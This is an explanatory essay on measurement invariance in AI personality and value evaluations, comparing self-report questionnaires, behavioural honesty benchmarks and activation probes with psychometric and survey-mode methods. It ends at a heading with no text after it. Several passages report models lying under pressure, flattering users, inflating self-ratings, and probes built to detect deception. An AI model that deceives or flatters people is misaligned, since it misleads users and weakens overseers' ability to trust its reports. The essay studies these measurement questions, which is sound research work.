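# Measurement invariance in AI value and personality evaluations: comparing questionnaires, behaviour and activations

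## Values, traits and three ways of measuring them in a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Developers train it first on an enormous body of text, then on a smaller set of examples and human feedback, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they intend. The resulting models differ in how they behave. Some flatter the people they talk to, and some are more easily pressured into saying something false. Researchers describe these differences in terms of human values and personality, and try to measure them.

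Researchers use three elicitation methods to obtain scores. They give models questionnaires written for people, watch what models do in tasks, and compute scores from the numbers inside the network while it runs. Whether the three methods measure the same attribute is a question of measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if equal levels of an attribute give the same distribution of scores regardless of group or method. The idea comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, where researchers use it to decide whether a test works the same way for different groups, such as men and women or speakers of different languages.

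### One model, three honesty scores

The quickest way to measure a model's honesty is to ask the model about it. A researcher might show it the statement "I tell the truth even when it is unwelcome" and request a rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The model's answer, for example a 5, is a self-report.

A behavioural measure takes more work. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts in which a false statement would serve the model's task, such as drafting a press statement for a client with something to hide. They also asked the model about the same fact three times, neutrally worded, and took a consistent answer as its belief. They counted a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicted that belief. The honesty score is one minus the proportion of lies, and evasive replies do not count as lies. Among the models they listed in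 early 2025, all since superseded, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6 to 63.0 per cent. Suppose the model in question lies in 30 per cent of cases and so scores 0.70.

The last method measures activations, the intermediate numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and successive layers revise that list using the tokens that came before, until the final layer converts it into probabilities for the next token. Activations change with every token, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, and some directions in that space track properties of the text or of what the model is doing with it. A probe score is the projection of an activation onto such a direction, calculated by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and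 adding up the products. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows these scores token by token for a pair of examples that differ only in the persona assigned to the model, with higher scores indicating a more deceptive reading. Suppose the researcher has used labelled examples to find a direction of this kind, and the model averages −1.3 on it.

The researcher now has scores of 5, 0.70 and −1.3. Because the scores share no unit, the researcher can check whether the measures agree only by comparing many models, or one model under many conditions. If they agree, higher self-rated honesty should go with less frequent lying and lower deception scores. But the scores could also correlate across different developers' models without a single attribute behind them, if some developers train their models to describe themselves as honest and separately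 train them to refuse deceptive requests.

The definitions of lying also differ. Ren and colleagues' definition includes an intention that someone accept the falsehood. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of lie detectors, requires only that the model make a false statement while believing it false. Under this definition, a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The questionnaire item concerns candour, meaning the willingness to tell unwelcome truths rather than keep quiet. The benchmark tests only explicit falsehoods and deliberately leaves out lies of omission, so a model could get 5 on the questionnaire item and 0.70 on the benchmark without contradiction.

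### Constructs and latent variables

Honesty in this example is a construct, the attribute a measure is meant to capture. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A researcher can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting the correlation. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. That claim rests on the whole pattern of correlations, which in their example also includes 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and close to zero with social class or career aims.

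For most constructs, no single measure can serve as the standard for checking the others. Cronbach and Meehl use temperature as a comparison. People first had reason to trust mercury thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than the human sense of heat, physics explained why, and people stopped using touch as the standard. A set of pressure prompts may be a poor standard for honesty, even though behaviour is what matters for many practical purposes, because somebody chose the situations and they may not be representative.

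A latent variable is the statistical counterpart of a construct: an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from observed scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument against giving human tests to AI systems, write the usual model as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the observed score on item i and ξ is the latent variable. The loading λ_i is the change in the expected score when ξ rises by one unit, the intercept α_i is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε_i is error. In the honesty example, the items would be the self-rating, the task score and the probe score. For one ξ to underlie all three, every loading must differ from zero, and the probe's loading must be negative because high probe scores mean deception. ξ must also account for the entire relation among the scores, so among equally honest models, a high self-rating should tell us nothing more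 about how often a model lies. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) calls this second condition local independence.

Self-reports seem to do poorly on the first requirement. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports an average correlation of only +0.04 between what models said directly about their own behaviour and what they did.

The equation describes differences among subjects. Borsboom and colleagues stress that it implies almost nothing about the processes inside any one subject, so a good fit across a thousand people does not show that extraversion works as a cause within each of them. With language models, the subjects could be different models or one model under different instructions, and it is not obvious which.

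### The questionnaires

Most questionnaires that researchers give to models come from two bodies of work on people. One is the Big Five, a scheme of broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a proneness to negative emotion) and openness to experience. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, measures them with 44 short items, and the IPIP-NEO uses 300. A revision of the BFI, available from the Colby Personality Lab as *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, renames neuroticism "negative emotionality" and divides the five traits into 15 narrower ones. The copy at EMERGE, a collection of survey measures hosted by the University of California, San Diego, includes the item "Is original, comes up with new ideas", which respondents rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

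Values differ from traits, since a person can prize achievement without being diligent. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* treats values as criteria people use to evaluate actions, other people and events, and distinguishes ten of them: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle in which neighbours, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together, while opposites, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes what matters to a person in a sentence or two and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. According to the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), before such instruments existed, survey researchers mostly inferred values from attitude questions about religion, politics or work, without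 a theory of the full set of values.

Agreement with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. For extraversion, "I am the life of the party" is forward-keyed and "I tend to be quiet" would be reverse-keyed. On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6 before averaging. Half of the 60 items in the revised Big Five Inventory are reverse-keyed. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, and analysts usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their answers to correct for people who rate everything highly.

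Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, put such items to a model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, "1" to "5", and taking the most likely one. They presented each item on its own so that earlier items could not influence later ones. One model answering one questionnaire gives a single data point, which is not enough to calculate correlations. So they told the model to answer in keeping with one of 50 short self-descriptions (one begins "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") and varied the instructions around the item, which gave 1,250 response profiles per model. They used these profiles in place of the sample of people in an ordinary study. The correlations therefore describe how one model's answers shift across characters and wordings, not how models differ from one another.

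### Reliable and wrong

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if the measurement were repeated. Validity is whether the scores capture the intended construct. Questionnaires for models are prone to producing scores that are reliable but not valid.

Three imaginary models each give the same answer to every item, regardless of its content. A researcher measures their honesty first with six forward-keyed items, then with a version in which three of the six are reverse-keyed.

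| Model | Answer to every item | Score, all six forward-keyed | Score, three forward and three reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On the all-forward version, the researcher gets the same ranking every time and the items agree perfectly, so reliability is as high as it can be. But the scores only rank the models by the number each one favours, which has nothing to do with honesty. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues more generally that a response bias, a tendency to answer by the format and not the content, can produce stable differences between models and high reliability estimates just as a real trait can.

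Reverse-keyed items expose the problem in the table, since the differences between the models vanish and all three score 3. But a model that gives the same answer to every item can then look like an ordinary person. Sühr and colleagues note that average human scores on the Big Five ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample.

Trait scores may also be unreliable. According to earlier work reviewed in *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, or reordering the answer options, can significantly shift a model's scores.

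Behavioural scores can also measure something other than the intended trait. Ren and colleagues criticise developers for presenting truthfulness benchmarks as tests of honesty when the benchmarks mostly measure what a model knows. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). Ranking those models by factual accuracy would therefore tend to place the less honest ones higher.

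To assess validity, psychometricians check that measures of the same construct agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different constructs do not agree too much (discriminant validity). Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO correlated with extraversion scores on the BFI, and whether that correlation exceeded the correlations with the other four traits by at least 0.40 on average. Some of their 18 models passed, mostly larger ones with further training to follow instructions. These results are evidence of validity, but limited evidence, because both instruments are rating scales and any response bias specific to rating scales will affect both. Agreement between a questionnaire and a task would be much less likely to arise by accident.

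Probe scores need the same scrutiny. The activation probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did well when a prompt told the model to lie, but much worse, in some cases no better than chance, when the lie came from training. A probe may pick up something that accompanies lying in one setting but not in another.

### What a trait score commits one to

Sühr and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. A neuroticism score for a language model might likewise be a reading of something the model doesn't have. The model can agree that it worries a lot without feeling anxious, because it learned from text by people who do worry. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, notes that language models learned to show signs of pain by imitation, whereas we do not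 suppose that animals did.

Researchers can keep measuring without settling this. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for states that can be attributed to a system by interpreting its behaviour, whether or not it has real beliefs or desires. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the models people converse with as quasi-agents in this sense. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) explains that this is a stipulation about words, not a theory of what belief is. Ren and colleagues similarly define a model's belief by the consistency of its answers. An honesty score can therefore be informative even about a system with no inner life.

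What the score measures is less settled, and researchers interpret it in two ways. The more modest interpretation is that a score summarises response tendencies. In their review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "construct" for systematic patterns in a model's output and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, likewise treat questionnaire scores as tendencies under standardised prompts. Some evidence supports this caution. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the traits perceived in a model's dialogue changed with its assigned role and style even when the personality specification stayed the same.

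The bolder reading treats the score as evidence of a disposition, something about the model that produced these answers and will affect its behaviour elsewhere. Like the fragility of glass, such a disposition does not require consciousness. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the characters that models adopt as stable dispositional profiles that an observer can recognise on different occasions, and identifies the helpful assistant as the character that later training favours. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also examine dispositions to act, along with internal representations, when they ask whether models have beliefs and desires.

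Borsboom and colleagues describe this difference in statistical terms. Socioeconomic status is a summary that researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise therefore raises a person's status, but researchers don't expect status to cause the pay rise. Psychologists normally assume the opposite direction for a trait such as dominance, where being dominant leads people to agree that they like power over others. If honesty is a summary, three honesty scores that disagree are summaries of different things and none of them is mistaken, but if honesty is a disposition, at least one of the scores is a bad measure of it.

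Borsboom and colleagues go further and argue that latent variable models make sense only on the disposition reading. If a latent variable were just a weighted sum of scores, each set of items would define its own variable, and tests with different items could not measure the same thing. One can also misjudge a subject's position only if the subject has a true position. The argument seems right, and it means that anyone who asks whether a questionnaire and a probe measure the same honesty has already adopted the disposition reading, at least as a hypothesis. But it does not show that the disposition exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that when people toss coins and each toss is scored as a test answer, the data fit a standard latent variable model perfectly.

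It is also unclear what a language model's dispositions belong to, a problem with no close parallel in people. Candidates include the trained network, the character it is currently playing and, on Chalmers's view, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation. If honesty belongs to the character, a questionnaire answered by the default assistant and a task performed under a different persona may measure different subjects, so their scores could differ even if both measures were sound.

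## How measurement invariance is tested

If an anxiety questionnaire gives higher scores in one country than in another, people there may be more anxious, or they may just answer the questions differently. Psychologists test for invariance to tell these explanations apart. They can use the same statistics to compare methods of measurement instead of groups of people. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, a review of the field by Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), lists methods of data collection, cultures, languages and points in time as things researchers can compare.

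Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, give a compact definition. Let w be a subject's level on the latent variable, x the observed score, and v a group within the population that has the trait. A measure is invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for every x, w and v. F is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a score no higher than x, and the bar means "given". Once we know how honest a model is, learning which group it belongs to, or which method produced its score, should not change our prediction of the score. Groups can still differ. One developer's models may be more honest than another's, and an invariant measure would show it. The definition does presuppose that every member of the population has the trait, so anyone who applies it to people and language models together is assuming that the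 models have personality in the human sense.

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, considers this definition too strict and hard to check against data, because it concerns the entire distribution of scores. Researchers instead check parts of it with the factor model from the previous section, adding a label g for the group to the intercept α and the loading λ:

X_i = α_ig + λ_ig ξ + ε_ig

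Testing for invariance means finding out which of these labels the researcher can drop without making the model fit the data much worse.

### How unequal intercepts reverse a ranking

Suppose a questionnaire and a judge who rates the model's replies both score honesty on the same five-point scale. Both have a loading of 0.8, so a one-unit rise in honesty raises either score by 0.8. The questionnaire's intercept is 3.0 and the judge's is 3.6, so the judge's score is 0.6 higher at every level of honesty.

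A researcher compares one model's questionnaire score with a judge's rating of another model. The first model has a latent honesty level of 0.5, so its questionnaire score is 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4. The second model is less honest, with a latent level of 0, but gets a higher score of 3.6.

The extra 0.6 in the judge's scores doesn't change the differences between models scored by the same method. The judge would have scored the two models 4.0 and 3.6, and they would have scored 3.4 and 3.0 on the questionnaire, a gap of 0.4 either way. A researcher who knew about the extra 0.6 could subtract it.

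That remedy stops working if the judge's loading is 0.2.

| Latent level | Questionnaire (3.0, loading 0.8) | Judge (3.6, loading 0.8) | Judge (3.6, loading 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The two models now differ by 0.4 on the questionnaire and by 0.1 in the judge's ratings. A training change that raised honesty by half a unit would look four times as effective on the questionnaire as in the judge's ratings. Adding a constant to one method's scores cannot reconcile the two, because the judge's rating is 1.2 higher than the questionnaire score at the lowest level in the table, 0.6 higher at level 0 and equal to it at level 1. Above level 1, the judge's rating is lower.

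### The steps of the test

The example gave the loadings and intercepts, but in practice researchers have to estimate them, which is impossible with only one score per group. If one group averages 0.6 higher, its intercept may be 0.6 higher, or the group may be 0.75 units more honest, since 0.75 times the loading of 0.8 is 0.6. Using several items that measure the same latent variable helps to separate these explanations.

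Researchers estimate loadings from how items vary together. If two items are related only through the latent variable, their covariance is the product of their loadings and the variance of the latent variable. Suppose that variance is set to 1 and three items have covariances of 0.48 (items one and two), 0.32 (one and three) and 0.24 (two and three). The square of item one's loading is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The other two loadings are 0.6 and 0.4. Intercepts are estimated from item averages, because an item's average in a group is its intercept plus its loading times the group's average latent level.

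The most popular procedure is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which the statistician Karl Jöreskog introduced in 1971. The researcher specifies in advance which items measure which latent variable, fits that model to all groups at once, and then refits it repeatedly, each time forcing more parameters to be equal across groups.

| Level | What the researcher holds equal | Condition for passing | Comparison it permits |
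|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which latent variable | The model fits acceptably in every group | None |
| Metric | The above, and loadings | Fit is not much worse than configural | Associations, such as covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients |
| Scalar | The above, and intercepts | Fit is not much worse than metric | Associations and average latent levels |
| Strict | The above, and error variances | Fit is not much worse than scalar | The same as scalar |

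Configural invariance would fail if honesty items formed one cluster in one developer's models but split into candour and accuracy in another's. Leitgöb and colleagues also look for standardised loadings above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in each group. Passing this step isn't enough to compare scores, because an item can load at 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in another while the pattern stays the same.

With metric invariance, a unit of the latent variable means the same in every group. A researcher could then test whether honesty falls by the same amount in two groups of models for each tenfold increase in training compute. The judge with a loading of 0.8 meets this requirement, unlike the judge with a loading of 0.2. Comparing average honesty also requires equal intercepts, and the generous judge doesn't meet that requirement.

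Testing each level of invariance requires a threshold for how much worse the model may fit. The chi-square statistic measures how far the averages and covariances in the data are from those the model implies. Adding constraints increases it, and a significance test shows whether the increase is larger than chance would produce. In large samples this test rejects invariance over trivial differences, so many researchers rely on the comparative fit index (CFI) instead. The CFI runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated. By the usual rule, a level passes if the CFI drops by no more than about 0.01.

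*Invariance and item bias of the Mental Health Continuum Short-Form* reports typical results. It compared South African first-year students who spoke Afrikaans, English, Sesotho or Setswana on a well-being questionnaire. The CFI was 0.940 for the configural model, 0.936 with equal loadings, and 0.923 with equal intercepts as well. The limit for each drop is 0.010, so the model with equal loadings passed, with a drop of 0.004, but adding equal intercepts failed, with a drop of 0.013. Releasing one constraint raised the CFI to 0.926, which is 0.010 below the model with equal loadings and exactly at the limit.

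On the same data, a chi-square test rejects even metric invariance. The statistic rose by 59.84 when the researchers added the 33 constraints for equal loadings, which exceeds the cutoff of about 47.4 at the 5 per cent level. The choice of criterion seems to matter across the literature too. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, reviewed published tests and found that those reporting indices such as the CFI tended to reach higher levels of invariance.

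### Comparing two particular models

An auditor often wants to compare two particular models rather than the averages of two groups. Sočan shows that scalar invariance is not enough for this when the auditor uses total scores. Scalar invariance guarantees that equally honest models have the same expected score. But the auditor has to infer honesty from the score, and so needs to know whether two models with the same score have the same expected honesty.

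The answer depends on reliability. When a score is noisy, the best estimate of the trait lies closer to the average of the subject's group. In Sočan's model,

expected latent level = κ(1 − ω) + ωC

where κ is the group's average latent level and C is the total score converted into latent units. The coefficient omega (ω) is the share of variance in total scores that comes from the latent variable. Suppose that two models have the same converted score of 1 and come from groups that both average 0. If omega is 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the expected levels are 0.9 and 0.6. If omega is 0.8 in both groups but one group's average is higher by 0.5, the expected levels differ by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The discrepancy is therefore small when both measurements are highly reliable.

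If the groups are two methods applied to the same models, the average latent level is necessarily the same for both. An auditor would then mainly need to check that the methods are equally reliable, which scalar invariance does not ensure.

Most researchers skip strict invariance because comparing average latent levels does not require equal error variances. But a rating from 1 to 5 is a category, and the usual factor model treats it as a continuous quantity. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that this affects comparisons of raw averages, which most studies of language models report. Raw averages of rating items are comparable only under full strict invariance, a use of strict invariance that the table leaves out. Scalar invariance is enough for comparing latent averages if the items offer more than two options, but not if they are yes-or-no questions.

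### When only some items fail

Survey data rarely support full invariance. Researchers usually settle for partial invariance, letting the items that differ between groups have different parameters in each group and keeping the rest equal. They commonly require at least two items per latent variable to have equal loadings, and equal intercepts too if they want to compare averages. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance reported for about a third of tests.

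Two items are needed because a latent variable has no natural unit. Researchers often set one by choosing a marker item and fixing its loading at 1 and its intercept at 0 in every group. Fixing these values makes them equal across groups, so the marker alone can't test invariance. Hox, De Leeuw and Zijlmans (2015), in *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys*, state the minimum as the marker plus at least one more invariant item.

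Two items are still a weak basis for comparing groups. If both are biased in the same way, they will appear consistent with each other, and the unbiased items will appear biased. With three or more groups, different pairs of groups may also be linked by different items. Some studies have found partial invariance inadequate, while later simulations cited by Leitgöb and colleagues found that it works under a range of conditions.

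Researchers can also require only approximate equality. In a Bayesian version of the test, they assume that differences between groups' loadings follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A variance of 0.01, for example, keeps most differences within about 0.2 of zero. This method suits data with many small differences that cancel out. When a loading differs greatly between groups, the method pulls it towards the average and distorts the other loadings.

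Researchers who work on single items speak of differential item functioning, or DIF. An item shows DIF when subjects with the same level of the trait but from different groups tend to answer it differently. In uniform DIF the gap is the same at every level of the trait, as with unequal intercepts. In nonuniform DIF the gap changes with the level, as with unequal loadings. A common way to look for uniform DIF is to add group membership to the equation for each item:

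X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + β_i G + ε_i

G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and a separate equation allows the groups to differ in average ξ. If β_i is still not zero, group membership affects the answer other than through the trait. The item "I tell the truth even when it is unwelcome" might show this pattern if one developer had trained its models on documents with nearly the same wording. Those models would rate themselves higher on this item than equally honest models from other developers. The method needs fewer respondents than multi-group analysis, but it assumes equal loadings and misses nonuniform DIF unless the researcher adds the product of ξ and G.

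Finding such an item can itself be informative. *Don't let MI be misunderstood*, a preprint on causal models of measurement, argues that treating invariance only as a precondition for comparison overlooks what its failure can reveal about a construct. In the honesty example, the failure would be evidence that training had changed how models respond to a phrase without changing how honest they are.

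### What the test takes for granted

A researcher can hold an item's loading equal across methods only if the methods share that item. A self-rating, a set of pressure prompts and a probe have no items in common, so comparing them requires another design, such as measuring several traits by each method and comparing the correlations.

Factor analysis also needs many respondents who differ from one another, which is why Serapio-García and colleagues assigned personas to their models. Sühr and colleagues (2023) gave a questionnaire to models without personas, and the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even after they raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. They got enough variation only by assigning personas or fixing the answer to the first question, and collected 100 completed questionnaires in each case.

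A hundred answers from one model are not a hundred independent respondents. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cite a standard correction from survey sampling called the design effect:

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per model and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model. If ten models answer 100 times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Researchers who ignore this correlation will find tiny differences statistically significant. Even when they account for it, having few models raises the false-positive rate. According to Didenko and colleagues, a test with a nominal rate of 5 per cent has a real rate of 8 to 12 per cent with 11 to 20 models.

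Testing the same AI models with two methods creates another kind of dependence, because the scores come in pairs. Multi-group analysis treats the groups as separate samples. This design is closer to a panel study that questions the same people twice. Researchers analyse such studies by fitting one statistical model to both sets of answers and letting each item's errors correlate over time.

Finally, the factor model has to be right. Each step of the test compares a model with a less constrained one, and a small drop in fit means little if the first model fit poorly. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers have habitually tested the configural model inadequately and that a large backlog of flawed assessments remains. The South African study's starting CFI of 0.940 is below the 0.95 that many researchers now expect of a good fit. The configural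 step can fail outright with language models. Sühr and colleagues found the five-factor pattern of the revised Big Five Inventory in people's answers but not in those of the three language models they tested.

### Bias that passes the test

Even a perfect result does not prove that a questionnaire measures what its name suggests. Suppose that one method inflates every item in proportion to its loading, by an amount c. The factor model becomes

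X_i = α_i + cλ_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i = α_i + λ_i(ξ + c) + ε_i

The right-hand side also describes a group that really has c more of the trait. With loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and a c of 0.75, the items rise by 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30. Scalar invariance holds, and the increase appears in the results as a difference in honesty. Bias could plausibly take roughly this form, because a model trained to present itself well might inflate its ratings most on the items most obviously about honesty, which may well have the highest loadings.

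Random assignment can expose this kind of bias. Hox and colleagues add a step for surveys that randomly assign respondents to answer by web or by telephone. The two groups should then have the same average latent level, so any remaining difference points to a response shift caused by the mode. With language models, a researcher can go further and give the same model both versions of a test.

Comparing groups in this way will not reveal a bias common to all of them. The imaginary models in the previous section gave one favourite number to every item. If two large groups of such models answered the all-forward questionnaire, its items would have identical loadings and intercepts in both groups. The questionnaire would therefore pass every level of the test while measuring only a preference for certain numbers. Passing the test shows that a measure works the same way in both groups, but the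 researcher still has to find out what it measures.

In one experiment on how bad this problem can get, about 1,500 people answered questions about either the meaning of life or the meaning of the nonsense word "gavagai". Invariance held between the two versions, even though they could hardly have measured the same construct. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* draws on five experiments, including one with gavagai, to defend the tests against this sort of criticism. The example with favourite numbers doesn't depend on who is right about gavagai, because it follows from the equations.

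### Is the standard too strict?

Some researchers object that the tests reject usable measures. The dispute is sharpest over surveys that compare values across countries, where full invariance often fails. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that such failures do not show that people in different countries understand the questions differently. They attribute much of the problem to closed answer scales. Answers cannot go beyond the ends of the scale, so when a country's average is close to an end, there is little room for answers to vary together.

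If half of one country's respondents agree with each of two yes-or-no items, the covariance between the items can be as high as 0.25. In a country where 95 per cent agree with each item, it cannot exceed 0.0475. Since researchers estimate loadings from covariances, the loadings can differ between the two countries even if everyone understands the items in the same way. The same could happen with language models if training leads nearly all of one developer's models to choose 5 on items about honesty.

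Welzel and his co-authors also argue that failing invariance tests does little harm. Their main example is the Emancipative Values Index, a measure of support for personal freedom and equal opportunity, which fails the tests but still relates to other variables as their theory predicts. Welzel and Inglehart went further in an earlier paper, *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), arguing that a construct's items can be entirely unrelated among individuals while the construct is still strongly linked to other variables across countries. They would judge validity mainly by those links.

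Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, raise three objections to Welzel and co-authors, who treat values as formative constructs. A formative construct only summarises its items, as socioeconomic status does, whereas invariance tests assume a reflective construct, which causes the answers. First, Meuleman and colleagues find too little theoretical argument for the formative view and add that it makes an instrument harder to validate. Second, they note that factor models for ordered categories already exist, so the ends of a scale need not invalidate the analysis. Third, they argue that checking a construct against other variables presupposes comparable scores, which is what the researcher set out to establish. They give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions.

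Welzel and his co-authors defended their position in a reply, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), which gives a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance by themselves. In the wider debate, *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that measurement invariance is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology.

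Welzel and co-authors are right that a failed invariance test does not show why it failed. Models for ordered categories partly address the arithmetical objection, but they cannot recover much information when nearly everyone chooses the same option. The objection about formative constructs applies to comparisons of methods, because asking whether two methods measure the same honesty already assumes the reflective view.

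Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument about links to external variables. In the two-intercept example, scores from each method could predict a model's later conduct very well, yet comparing scores across methods would still rank the two models in the wrong order. In comparisons across countries, bias will often weaken correlations with external variables, but it can also create them. If people in richer countries were more willing to endorse statements about freedom whatever their values, the index would correlate with wealth even if the values themselves did not.

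Welzel's alternative also requires many groups. A researcher with data from dozens of countries can check whether the countries' average scores correlate with other facts about them. Three elicitation methods are too few to show such a pattern, and a researcher comparing a questionnaire score of 3.4 with a judge's rating of 3.6 has to know the intercepts.

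## What changes when the survey mode changes

Survey researchers have long had to work out whether two methods share the same intercepts, because they often collect answers to one question in several ways, called modes. The main modes are face-to-face interviews, telephone interviews, paper questionnaires and web questionnaires. A web survey costs little but misses people who are offline or ignore the invitation, so researchers often follow it up with interviews. Mixing modes has become almost inevitable in academic and official surveys, according to *Mixed-Mode* (de Leeuw, 2018), a review of thirty years of the practice.

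Researchers check whether the modes measure an attitude in the same way by treating each mode as a group in an invariance test, as they would treat each country. Web respondents form one group and telephone respondents another.

When an item has only a few answer options, researchers use thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold is the level of the latent variable at which a respondent moves from one option to the next, for example from "disagree" to "agree". If web respondents have lower thresholds than telephone respondents, they choose "agree" at a lower level of the attitude.

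### Who answers and how they answer

Average scores can differ between modes because different people answer in each mode (selection) or because the same person would answer differently in another mode (a measurement effect). Researchers don't want measurement effects, but de Leeuw points out that they do want selection, since a second mode that brought in the same kinds of people would add nothing.

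Hox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey about drinking. The web attracts younger respondents, who may drink more, and people also tend to admit more on the web than to an interviewer. Suppose web respondents report nine drinks a week on average and telephone respondents report five. In the notation of Cernat (2015), in *Using equivalence testing to disentangle selection and measurement in mixed modes surveys*, the gap is

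μ_ww − μ_tt = (μ_ww − μ_tw) + (μ_tw − μ_tt)

The first subscript gives the mode and the second gives the group of people, with w for web and t for telephone. So μ_tw is the average that the web respondents would have reported by telephone. The difference μ_ww − μ_tw is the measurement effect, because it compares the same people in two modes. The rest of the gap, μ_tw − μ_tt, is selection, the difference between the two groups when both answer by telephone. If μ_tw is seven, each accounts for two of the four drinks, but the researcher observes only μ_ww, which is nine, and μ_tt, which is five.

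Randomly assigning people to survey modes doesn't guarantee comparable groups of respondents, because many people don't respond and the mode affects who does. *Disentangling mode-specific selection and measurement bias in social surveys* (Buelens, van der Laan and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which the Dutch statistics office randomly assigned 8,800 people to four versions of a crime survey in 2011. The response rate was 61 per cent face to face, 49 per cent on paper, 45 per cent by telephone and 29 per cent on the web.

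The office then contacted the whole sample again, in person or by telephone, including the people who had not responded. Interviewers repeated the main crime questions, and about half of each original mode group took part. Because nearly everyone answered in the same mode this time, the researchers could use these second answers to compare the people who had responded in each original mode. The second interview did not cover employment, so they used official registers for that comparison.

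The table breaks down the gap between web and face-to-face averages. Nonresponse and coverage are both forms of selection. Coverage concerns people a mode cannot reach, such as those without internet access.

| Question | Face to face | Web | Due to nonresponse | Due to coverage | Due to measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences suffered per 100 inhabitants | 41.6 | 56.2 | −3.7 | +2.6 | +15.7 |
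| Feel unsafe at times (%) | 22.4 | 28.5 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +6.3 |
| In employment (%) | 56.1 | 65.1 | +5.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

Web respondents reported about a third more offences, and selection explains none of the increase. For employment, selection explains eight points of the nine-point difference between modes. Within the same experiment, changing the mode therefore had a large measurement effect on reported offences and a negligible one on reported employment.

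The estimates are rough because only 631 people answered on the web. A different calculation reduces the measurement effect on feeling unsafe from 6.3 to 3.7 points. The estimates are also relative to answers from face-to-face interviews, which may themselves be wrong. Still, *Informed Design of Mixed-Mode Surveys* (Klausch, 2014), a thesis on a large experiment with the same crime survey, similarly found that the same types of people took part in the different modes but could give very different answers.

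### Shifts in answers and changes in meaning

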